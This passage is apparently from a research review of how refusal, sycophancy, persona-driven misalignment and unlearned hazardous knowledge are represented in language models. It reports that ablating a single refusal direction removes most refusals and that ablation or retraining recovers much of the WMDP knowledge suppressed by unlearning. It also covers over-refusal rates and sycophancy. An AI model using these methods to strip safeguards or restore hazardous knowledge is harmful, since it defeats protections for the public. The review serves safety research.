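Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers to a wide range of questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona dimensions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, none were misaligned. Removing random dimensions instead left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona dimensions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time while the model remained coherent.

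Ablating the same dimensions after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its answers, worked much less well and eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The misalignment needs a few dimensions to form, but it then depends on them far less than refusal depends on its direction.

Nadaf also tested the disposition by something like the standard for skills. After editing the weights to remove the persona dimensions, Nadaf measured how much steering it took to make the edited model misbehave. If the edit had removed the disposition, it should have taken more steering, but it took exactly as much as in the unedited model. Dispositions can be as hard to remove permanently as skills are, at least by this method in this one model.

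Whole characters take more dimensions to represent than single traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The most important dimension roughly measured how similar a role was to the models' usual helpful assistant. Keeping activations within a normal range along a closely related direction reduced harmful and bizarre answers without degrading capabilities.

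The everyday name of a disposition is a poor guide to how many directions it involves. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) divides "evil" into four kinds, including sadism and harm done for an ideal, and finds that as the vector changes during pretraining, so does the kind of evil it produces. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also seems to cover several dispositions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares agreement with users' false claims, agreement with their true claims, and flattery, using only questions the models could answer correctly by themselves.

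In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to 0.07. The direction for flattery stayed nearly at right angles to both. Steering along each direction changed the behaviour it was derived from and had little effect on the other two.

The steering result is convincing evidence that flattery has its own direction, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement have separate directions. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers tried to raise agreement with false claims and lower agreement with true ones. A single direction for all agreement would have produced the same pattern, because agreement with true claims couldn't rise and agreement with false claims could hardly fall. The better evidence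 is that the directions diverge in the middle layers and that each still works after the researchers remove its overlap with the others.

Sycophantic agreement, unlike refusal, also appears to be localized in particular components. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a small set of early attention heads moves the user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt, where it biases the answer. Ablating those heads greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. The heads seem to matter because they carry a particular piece of information, much like the heads that fetch numbers for arithmetic.

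These dispositions are low-dimensional, meaning one to a few dozen directions out of thousands have a large effect on them. A single direction can switch off refusal more completely than is usual for a disposition.

### Deciding to reason and being able to

The results on reasoning and personality suggest a different distinction. A few directions may control whether a model uses any given process, while carrying out the process takes many more. Reasoning models make it possible to test this, because developers often train them from pretrained models that anyone can download and compare with the reasoning versions.

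Single directions control several habits of reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding or subtracting vectors makes two reasoning models backtrack, express uncertainty or test examples more or less often. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a vector trained at one layer to improve performance often recovers much of the gain from fine-tuning the whole model, which suggests that a single vector can supply much of a skill, if reasoning counts as one.

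Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate the decision to use a kind of reasoning from the reasoning itself. They sorted the sentences that a reasoning model wrote into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they trained a vector to push the pretrained model towards that kind of step. They then had the pretrained model solve problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to add.

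The results depended on whether the reasoning model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, or through distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's written reasoning. The table shows percentage scores on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Pretrained model | With vectors | Reasoning model |
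|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

The two 32B models started from the same pretrained model, which makes the difference between them especially informative. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the vectors closed 76% of the gap for the four models that had learned by reinforcement learning and 8% for the four distilled ones. (The paper gives 11% for distillation, which matches the average if one includes a fifth model that had both kinds of training.)

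Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught these models when to use kinds of reasoning they already had, while distillation taught them new kinds. If so, a few vectors can redirect a process the model already has but can't supply one it lacks. They acknowledge that the low figure for distillation could instead mean their method failed to find suitable vectors.

The vectors were few, and in the successful cases the pretrained model received them on only about 5–12% of tokens, but a complete reasoning model with billions of parameters chose which vector to use and when. The experiment therefore doesn't show that deciding when to reason is simple. When the researchers chose the type of step at random, the share of the gap they closed fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models they checked. Refusal likewise involves a large computation that produces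 a compact signal.

A pretrained model may also contain a direction without responding to it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector, computed from a pretrained model's activations, that makes the corresponding reasoning model backtrack but does not have this effect on the pretrained model. Finetuning must have changed how later layers use the signal. Learning when to use a process can therefore involve building part of the connection to it, which makes the decision harder to separate from the process.

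The generalization could be true merely by definition. If a capability is anything a model can do when steered, then the model already had any capability that a single vector brings out, and the vector changed only a disposition. No experiment could then find a capability that one vector supplies. The claim becomes testable if one measures how much of a particular improvement a few fixed vectors can reproduce, as Venhoff and colleagues did, because the result could have been the same for both kinds of training.

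Exploit writing probably also involves both choices and skill. A direction might well control whether a model looks for vulnerabilities when it reads code, or how readily it tries a second approach after the first fails. Ablating such a direction could lower the model's score on a hacking test, but the weights would still contain its knowledge of how memory and operating systems behave and its ability to reason about them.

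## How refusal training produces a low-dimensional refusal

The way developers teach refusal may also explain the contrast. A training set may contain thousands of refusals that open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", however different the requests are. Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that this repetition pushes the activations for many harmful requests in nearly the same direction, which makes refusal easy to remove by ablating one vector.

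Two averages always differ along one line, however a model learned to refuse, but individual harmful requests could still be scattered in many directions around their average. Labunets tries to explain why they mostly aren't scattered this way.

### The first token of a refusal

In supervised fine-tuning, a model reads a harmful request paired with a written refusal and learns to predict the refusal token by token. Labunets analyses only the first of these tokens, r. Let h be the last layer's activation just before the answer begins. The score for each token k is h multiplied by that token's own vector w_k (plus a constant), and the scores determine the probabilities p. The loss on the first token is

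ℓ = −log p(r),

which is large when the model considers r unlikely. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to h would raise the loss fastest, is

g = W(p − e_r) = Wp − w_r,

where the columns of W are the token vectors and e_r has a 1 for token r and 0 for every other token. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes h the opposite way, along w_r − Wp. This is towards the vector of the refusal's first token and away from the average vector of the tokens the model currently expects.

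Suppose the vocabulary is just "I", "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here", and that the four token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. For one harmful request, the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.1. For another, it gives 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8. If both refusals begin with "I", the two pushes are

(0.95, −0.05, −0.8, −0.1) and (0.95, −0.05, −0.1, −0.8),

with a cosine similarity of 0.68. If the second refusal begins with "Sorry" instead, its push is (−0.05, 0.95, −0.1, −0.8), and the similarity drops to 0.04.

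Two pushes can also be similar because they both move the model away from the same opening. If the model assigned "Sure" a probability of 0.8 for both requests, the similarity would be 0.36 even if the refusals opened differently. Varying the refusals therefore can't remove all the similarity if the model would otherwise have begun its answers the same way.

Training changes activations indirectly, by adjusting weights, so the change in h only roughly follows this push. For a small step of size η, the change is about −ηJJᵀg, where J describes how h responds to each weight. Labunets took one small training step on a single example, recorded how the activations changed, and restored the weights before trying the next example.

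### Counting the directions

Stable rank measures how many directions carry most of a matrix's weight. For a matrix M whose rows are vectors, such as the pushes from many training examples, it is

sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂².

The numerator is the sum of all the squared entries. The denominator, the square of the largest singular value, is the sum of the rows' squared components along the direction where that sum is largest. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows are parallel, and k if they have the same length and are divided equally among k perpendicular directions.

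Labunets applies this to a matrix E that records how each refusal in a training set begins. E has a row for each of N refusals and a column for each token, with a 1 marking the refusal's first token. There are N ones in total, so the numerator is N. The rows for different tokens are perpendicular, so the best single direction is that of the commonest token, and the denominator is the number of refusals that begin with it, c_max. Therefore

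sr(E) = N / c_max = 1 / f_max,

where f_max is the commonest token's share of the refusals.

If 900 of 1,000 refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 1,000/900, or 1.11. If ten openings are equally common, it is 10. The share of the most common opening matters much more than the number of different openings. In the first case, the other 100 refusals could all begin differently, making 101 openings, and the stable rank would still be 1.11. A developer who added a few rare variants to a standard refusal would hardly change the stable rank.

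The lemma describes only the targets, but ablation works best in the middle layers. The signal affects those layers only if it persists after E is subtracted from the model's predictions, the result is multiplied by the token vectors, and the gradient is passed back through several layers. Labunets proves that multiplying every gradient by the same matrix raises or lowers the stable rank by a factor of at most κ², where κ is the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix stretches any vector. In a real transformer, however, the matrix differs from prompt to prompt, and the bounds become too loose to be useful over many layers.

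Labunets therefore measured the effect in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers. The experiment paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals that had between 1 and 16 different openings, and using more openings raised the stable rank of the gradients. In the last layer the rise soon levelled off, because the model's own predictions stayed the same, as in the "Sure" example. Between the last layer and layer 7, the stable rank grew by a factor of 2.27 on average. A second experiment that varied the openings by choosing different prompts gave a similar factor for gradients (2.16) but a slight decrease for the activation changes (0.83).

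The lemma predicts the trend in the gradients' stable rank better than its exact value. In the first experiment, the stable rank of the gradients at layer 7 ranged from 0.50 to 1.94 times that of the targets, depending on the number of openings.

### What the experiments on OLMo-2 found

The Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of its OLMo-2 model from each stage of training. The pretrained version refused hardly any of 60 harmful prompts, and Labunets found no direction whose ablation made a noticeable difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them and had a working refusal direction, already closely aligned with the final model's.

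This timing fits the account, but ablation stopped far fewer refusals at that stage than after preference training and reinforcement learning, which the derivation doesn't cover. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already reported something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating each version's own refusal direction lowered refusals from 99% to 79% in a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and from 98% to 1% in the Instruct version, which had gone through every stage. The two versions come from different developers, so other differences in training could be responsible. Still, later training may well make refusal more dependent on one direction, and repeated openings in supervised fine-tuning wouldn't explain that.

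Labunets next tested how well single training steps predict the refusal direction, using seven sets of harmful prompts. At layer 7, steps on refusals moved the activations towards the refusal direction on average, while steps on compliant answers or random English words moved them away from it. The activation changes and the displacements of individual harmful prompts from the harmless average both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, which suggests that both are concentrated in very few directions.

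The main axis of the activation changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring the sign. This is far above chance in 2,048 dimensions, but ablating a direction with that similarity would still leave 69% of an activation's component along the refusal direction (1 − 0.56²). The agreement was even weaker for the variation around the averages. At layer 7, the overlap depended more on which prompts Labunets used than on whether the training target was a refusal.

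Another problem is that these steps started from the finished Instruct model, which already had a refusal direction. Pushing the model's activations along that direction may be the easiest way to make it slightly more likely to say "I'm sorry". If so, the alignment would appear even if something else had created the direction.

The fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence because it changes the training data. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry prompts and trained separate copies of the model to refuse them, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. Labunets then compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the prompts. Copies trained on more openings had displacements with a higher stable rank, and ablation stopped fewer of their refusals.

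At its peak, ablation lowered the refusal rate by 55 percentage points with 8 openings and by 37.5 with 16, a difference of seven refusals on 40 prompts. In both runs, the effect peaked early in training and then shrank, so the amount of training matters as well as the variety of openings.

The result is promising but narrow. It comes from one small model, fine-tuned on artificial refusals of harmless questions, and the analysis stops at the first token. Labunets also estimated each refusal direction from the same prompts used to test it, and ablated only one direction at a time. Someone trying to remove refusal could ablate several, which worked better than ablating one in experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues. Labunets concludes that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

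### Three ways to teach the same refusals

If the form of the training examples shapes refusal, different training methods should produce different kinds of refusal in the same model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by applying three methods to pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second added, before each response, written reasoning about whether the request was harmful. The third, a form of preference training called ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

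The settings were the same throughout, and the data largely matched. The two supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts because it needed preference pairs.

For each model, the table shows the percentage of 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts that succeeded and the percentage of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model refused.

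| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 55.5, 6.0 | 59.1, 0.4 | 51.2, 17.2 |
| Supervised | 47.8, 59.6 | 44.2, 36.0 | 35.3, 62.4 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3, 42.8 | 38.6, 0.8 | 36.6, 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8, 34.4 | 3.4, 31.6 | 18.8, 32.0 |

ORPO blocked the most attacks in every model but also made the models refuse about a third of the harmless prompts. Training with reasoning blocked fewer attacks and usually caused less over-refusal, especially in Gemma.

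The training method also affected the refusal direction inside the models. In Llama and Qwen, training with reasoning produced a refusal direction whose length, relative to the average activation, rose gradually through the layers. After ordinary supervised training or ORPO, it peaked between layers 22 and 30 and then declined. Gemma didn't follow this pattern as clearly. In all three models, the directions from ordinary supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning.

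A refusal signal can spread over more layers without involving more directions or components. In Gemma, training with reasoning made refusal depend disproportionately on a few MLPs, while under the other two methods all the components tested had roughly similar effects on refusal.

The results for reasoning are also hard to reconcile with an account based on first tokens. After this training, Gemma began its responses to both harmful and harmless prompts with the marker that opens its reasoning. The first token therefore didn't distinguish refusals from other responses, so the model must have learned when to refuse from later tokens.

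Nguyen, Dras and Naseem describe a "trilemma". They want refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, that can be strengthened without harming capabilities, and that developers can correct with small, targeted edits. None of the methods achieved all three. Steering Llama towards refusal soon ruined its answers to general knowledge questions. For the version given ordinary supervised training, the score fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a moderate steering strength and to zero at a higher one. Gemma's scores hardly changed under similar steering.

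After ORPO training, steering Gemma away from refusal reduced the share of harmless prompts it refused from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the attack success rate rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. Steering a single attention head instead slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts.

"Trilemma" may be too strong a word, because the study gives no reason why the three properties should be incompatible. Gemma trained with reasoning came fairly close to having all three. It refused almost no harmless prompts, and steering it towards refusal cut attack success from 36.0% to 17.2% without lowering its general knowledge score. Its main shortcomings were uneven dependence on components and the extra computation needed to write out its reasoning, though the second isn't one of the three properties. The steering results come from single runs, and simply repeating a run of one Gemma model changed its response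 to 18 of 256 harmless prompts from refusal to compliance.

### Models that refuse before refusal training

This account has trouble explaining why models refuse some requests before anyone has trained them to. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three pretrained models. These models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the pretrained models weren't refusing at random.

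In two of the pretrained models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, ablating the refusal direction stopped almost all of these refusals. A direction taken from the chat version also worked in the pretrained version. Kissane and colleagues infer that chat training mainly strengthened a mechanism these models already had.

Such refusals may have come from the pretraining data. When these two models were trained, the web contained many responses copied from ChatGPT, and some developers were adding synthetic text or filtering out unsafe material. Kissane and colleagues therefore also tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half the harmful requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. One of the researchers later reported that Pythia 12B, an older model with a public training set, refused 13% of harmful requests, but all of them when a system prompt described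 a helpful and polite assistant. Pretrained models may have learned that characters described as assistants turn down such requests.

Ablating a refusal direction didn't stop LLaMA 1 from refusing. It did work in Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA 1, but only with the direction extracted from Vicuna itself. We would expect this pattern if training on repeated, ChatGPT-style refusals helped concentrate refusal in one direction, whether during pretraining or afterwards. The evidence is weak, though, because LLaMA 1 was also less capable and often gave muddled answers.

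Even in newer models, post-training can change the refusal direction considerably. Du and colleagues found that the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests, but its refusal direction had very little in common with that of the Instruct version. Ablating the pretrained model's direction in the Instruct version lowered refusals only from 98% to 95%. They found similarly poor transfer from the pretrained to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, although the chat direction had worked in the pretrained version. A chat model's direction can apparently control the weaker refusals of its pretrained version even when the reverse isn't true.

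In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind refusal in pretrained models. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of one set of harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. The researchers searched each model for a small set of MLP neurons that would produce refusals with the other MLP neurons switched off, and whose removal would lead to compliance. The sets they found contained less than 1% of each model's parameters. The models refused every harmful request when only those MLP neurons were left on, and none when they were removed.

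The second result is more convincing than the first. A model that has lost almost all its MLPs may well refuse everything, and searching so many neurons for a refusal could produce one that the intact model wouldn't give. The sets also weren't unique. Two independent searches of the same model found sets with an overlap of only 0.26 (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set). After several steps of safety training, the set in Llama-3-8B had a similarity of about 0.60 to the original.

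Yu and colleagues then restricted safety training to the neurons they had found. Averaged over four runs, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B from 50% to 5%. Training an equally small random set of neurons still reduced it to 20%. Evidently, a model can learn to refuse through many different small sets of neurons, though some work better than others. This fits the idea that a model has relatively little to learn in order to refuse.

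Some researchers now deliberately teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of conversations, created from harmful web pages, in which an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding reflections on safety to pretraining lowered the success rate of attacks on the pretrained model from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in another version. Models trained this way could provide a good test of the first-token account, because their developers control the wording of the refusals from the start.

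### Why programming might be different

Pretraining does much less to concentrate a skill in one direction. A model learns to program by predicting every token in a vast number of programs, including variable names, brackets, numbers and comments. The gradient at each token has the same form, W(p − e_r), but r changes from token to token. If the most common token made up 5% of the code, the targets would have a stable rank of 20, compared with 1.11 when 90% of refusals begin with the same token.

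That comparison isn't quite fair, because it compares the first token of a refusal with all the tokens of a program. Answers to programming questions can also begin alike, perhaps with "Here is", and the pushes from those first tokens could be just as closely aligned. But the opening can settle whether a model refuses, whereas a model that has written "Here is" still has to write the whole program. The explanation from training data therefore depends on the difference between choosing a response and producing it.

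Nobody seems to have directly measured the contrast between refusal and capabilities. Labunets leaves open whether the same mechanism applies beyond refusal. A direct test would compare the stable rank of activation changes from refusals and from programs in the same model, both at the first token and at later ones.

Du and colleagues made the closest existing comparison, examining factual knowledge and truthfulness alongside refusal. Post-training hardly changed where Llama-3.1-8B stored facts, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher between the maps of storage locations before and after. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also changed little. Adding or subtracting the pretrained model's direction switched the Instruct model's answers between "true" and "false" about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did.

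This supports the idea that pretraining builds knowledge while post-training reshapes refusal. It also suggests that repeated openings in the training examples don't fully explain why refusal sits in a single direction, because pretraining produced a single, effective direction for truthfulness from varied text, without thousands of examples that began with the same words.

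## When removing a capability only stops its use

Post-hoc unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or skills. If pretraining builds most of a model's knowledge and later training mostly changes its behaviour, a short round of training meant to delete something might only teach the model not to use it. Several attempts at removal seem to have done this, at least in part.

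### A model that stops writing French

Languages make a good test case because researchers can easily test a model's writing and comprehension separately. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026), researchers ablated a single French-specific sparse autoencoder feature in Google's open Gemma 3 model. They then tested the model's ability to write, understand and translate French, along with its general reasoning on MMLU. The model stopped writing French, but its comprehension of French and its reasoning survived.

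*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models* (2025) had described the effect of similar ablations as a loss of "language-specific capabilities". That seems too broad if the model can still read the language. The feature more likely affects which language the model writes in. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) supports this with an experiment that switched the model to a language instead of removing one. It reports that changing one feature at one layer switched the output of two earlier Gemma models from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French. The switch worked up to 90% of the time and largely preserved the meaning. Changing one feature can't supply the vocabulary and grammar of French, so the models must already have been able to write it.

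Comprehension alone doesn't prove that the model kept the ability to write French, since many people can read a language they can't write. But the ablation changes the model's activations as it runs and leaves its weights alone, so the model would write French again as soon as the researchers stopped ablating. For a harder test, they could keep the ablation in place and try to elicit French another way, perhaps by supplying the first half of a French sentence.

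Factual knowledge seems harder to switch off this way. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used biology features to make a model fail some of the WMDP biology questions. Setting the features to zero was ineffective. They had to be set to negative values, which is closer to steering the model away from biology than to deleting its knowledge of it.

### A filter that counts as unlearning

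In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to remove whole skills: school mathematics, Python programming, and reading comprehension in each of seven languages. They used models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and did no training.

Their more successful method, Key Space Detection, first runs the model on examples of the unwanted skill and records the activation of every neuron in an MLP layer. If neuron i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ on these examples, the method defines a box in activation space:

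μᵢ − ασᵢ < vᵢ < μᵢ + ασᵢ for every neuron i

The number α sets the size of the box. When the activations v for a new request fall inside the box, the system stops the model and returns the message "Your query is not valid."

Requests for different skills are easy to separate in this way. In the last layer of Llama-3 8B, a box with α between 15 and 20 contained nearly all the school mathematics questions and none of the programming ones. In most tests, the method lowered performance on the target skill by over 80%, while lowering performance on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%.

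By the definitions used so far, this method removes no capability, although Li and colleagues call it nearly perfect skill unlearning. The weights are unchanged, and the model could still solve the problems if the filter didn't block them. The method gives the whole system a disposition to refuse, with a standard message and a simple rule for when to use it. It also shows that a simple rule can recognize a programming request even though programming skill is spread through the network.

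Their other method, Neuron Adjust, interferes with the computation itself. When a neuron's value looks more typical of the unwanted skill than of a skill to keep, the method usually replaces it with a value on the other side of the kept skill's average. This harmed other skills more. Making Llama-3 8B forget German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also made it significantly worse at one or more other languages, as one would expect if the languages share neurons.

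The researchers also tried deleting neurons, as Pochinkov and Schoots had done. When the aim was to forget programming but keep mathematics, deleting only 0.01% of the neurons made the models produce nonsense. Of the three methods, Key Space Detection scored best and interfered with the skill least. Judging unlearning only by whether performance drops a lot on the target skill and little elsewhere therefore favours methods that block a skill over methods that damage it.

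### Scrambling activations on hazardous text

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without such a filter, so developers who publish weights need to edit the weights instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the WMDP questions and proposed a way to unlearn the knowledge they test. In its first version, the researchers told a model that it was a novice or an expert at a hazardous subject and took the difference between the activations in the two cases. They then trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous text in the novice direction.

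A later version replaced this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which gives up on imitating a novice. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, it pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random vector and keeps those on other text close to the original ones. The training minimizes

L = E_hazardous ‖a′ − cu‖² + α E_harmless ‖a′ − a‖²,

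where a is the original model's activation at one layer and a′ is the new model's activation at the same place. The unit vector u is random but stays the same throughout training, c is a large number, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Neither term in RMU's loss refers to any particular fact. A model can satisfy both by learning to recognize hazardous text, adding a large vector when it does, and otherwise behaving as before. That mechanism would be very compact, and RMU appears to produce something like it in Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. On hazardous prompts, the activations at the layer RMU targets grow much larger in norm and stop resembling the original model's, and the model then writes gibberish.

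Ablating the directions RMU adds, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, makes the answers coherent again. It also recovers about 71% of the drop in the WMDP biology score and about 45% of the drop in the cybersecurity score. RMU therefore has a shallow effect, which is to add disruptive directions to the residual stream, and a deeper effect, which keeps some of the knowledge inaccessible even after those directions are removed.

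One possible explanation for the deeper part is that RMU changes what MLP neurons write but not what activates them. A neuron that used to add something useful on hazardous prompts may now add junk. Ablation removes the junk but can't restore the neuron's old contribution. Preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

RMU's target vector doesn't have to be random. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that when researchers used a vector for truthfulness instead, unlearning still worked and the models also did better on TruthfulQA. Unlearning with RMU is evidently much the same operation as steering a model towards a trait.

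Unlearning applied after training can install a new mechanism that resembles refusal. The model detects a kind of request, writes a signal along very few directions, and stops giving useful answers. A developer who turns to unlearning because refusal depends on a single direction may therefore end up with a second safeguard that depends largely on one other direction.

Refusal and unlearning can still work through separate mechanisms. In a Llama-3 8B model trained with a variant of RMU, ablating the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 0% but restored no hazardous knowledge. The 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points on the WMDP biology questions.

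*The WMDP Benchmark* assumes that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse. This is reasonable for an unedited model. After RMU, however, a model can score near chance while its weights still contain much of what it knew.

### How much knowledge returns

Retraining a model can reveal knowledge that unlearning left in its weights, but retraining on the same facts may teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using independent facts, such as the years of various historical events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths, and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so any large improvement must come from information that was still in the weights.

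Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the true answer, θ is the trained model's weights and U is the unlearning method, then U removes the information only if the mutual information between the new weights and the answer is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, nobody could tell from the weights which year was the right one, however they examined or trained them.

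All three methods tested, including RMU, fell far short of this. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This percentage overstates recovery somewhat, because guessing among four options already gets 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a model that had lost everything would still reach 36% of that score by guessing. Retraining recovered the facts even when RMU was applied strongly enough to lower accuracy on unrelated material to 25%.

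Facts added by fine-tuning, such as invented birthdays, were easier to remove. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35% on these facts. Testing an unlearning method on invented facts added this way may therefore make it look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

More recent tests show that how much of a capability can be recovered depends on the removal method. Llama-3 8B originally answered 73% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and RMU lowered this to 28%. Ablating one direction raised it to 54%, and fine-tuning on material unrelated to biology raised it to 70%. The score of a version trained to answer that it didn't know rose only from 35% to 42% with ablation and to 40% with fine-tuning. With some other removal methods, scores rose although the model still wrote incoherent text.

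Those scores come from the probabilities the model assigns to the four options, and a model can rank the right option highest without having regained the knowledge. When two of the models had to write out their answers after ablation, their reasoning supported only 40% and 47% of the newly correct answers. In the other cases, the reasoning contradicted the answer or was irrelevant to it.

Only 63% and 60% of the answers that were correct both before and after ablation passed the same check, so much of the bad reasoning probably reflects general damage from unlearning. The failure rate among recovered answers therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the recovery was an illusion. The samples were also small, but multiple-choice scores clearly overstate how much usable knowledge returns.

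Unlearning sometimes leaves knowledge easy to recover. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a test on a model trained to forget facts about fictitious authors. The model mostly avoided giving an author's name when asked for it. But when the researchers supplied the start of the answer, up to the name, the model usually completed it correctly, with a leakage score of 0.9. The training had suppressed the usual phrasing of the answer but left knowledge of the name largely intact. Labunets similarly argues that refusal training acts mainly on how a response begins.

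Unlearning also transfers poorly between languages. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested models in 174 languages after unlearning in one of them. When the question or the answer was in another language, fewer than 20% of the language combinations showed as much forgetting as the one used in training. By contrast, Wang and colleagues and Ivanova found that ablating the English refusal direction stopped refusals in every language they tested. Finding a signal that languages share is apparently much easier than finding everything that lets a model state a fact in each of them.

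### Removing only what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning is easy to reverse because it damages the wrong representations. A model can become less likely to say "The capital of France is Paris" by forgetting the fact, or by forgetting what "capital" means or how such sentences end. In a small Llama model, they found that an update to make this sentence less likely would weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much, but would weaken the same fact about France in Portuguese only 4% as much.

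If unlearning mostly breaks general representations, then further training on almost any related text will repair them, and the supposedly forgotten facts will return. CIR therefore tries to keep general representations out of the update. The update to an MLP's weight matrix is a product of two vectors, the activation a that enters the MLP and the gradient g that arrives from later layers. Before multiplying them, CIR removes the average direction m̂ from a, and then the k directions p₁, …, p_k along which activations vary most:

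a′ = a − m̂m̂ᵀa

a_pure = a′ − Σᵢ pᵢpᵢᵀa′

It does the same to g. This is directional ablation applied to the vectors that determine how the weights change, so the running model keeps those directions. What remains should be mostly specific to the fact.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP questions in biology and cybersecurity, then retrained the model on separate facts from the same subject, as Deeb and Roger had done. They report that CIR lowered post-retraining accuracy 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers, the best alternative, in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity, while raising prediction error on ordinary text by only 0.1%. Circuit Breakers trains a model's activations on harmful text to point away from their original direction.

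The ratios are so large partly because Circuit Breakers had almost no effect that survived retraining. Accuracies on the cybersecurity questions, from a separate experiment, are easier to interpret. After retraining, the model scored 57.2% with Circuit Breakers and 37.4% with CIR, where guessing would give 25%. CIR seems to have removed much of the knowledge, but not all of it. Some of the remaining accuracy could come from good guessing, because the longest option was often correct on questions where accuracy rose during retraining.

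In 50 runs with different versions of CIR, the researchers compared collateral damage with how well the unlearning lasted. Retraining reversed only the unlearning that came after prediction error on other text had risen by 0.1%. This fits their explanation and suggests that side effects are a warning sign that a method is suppressing knowledge in a way further training can undo. However, the evidence comes from one model and one kind of retraining.

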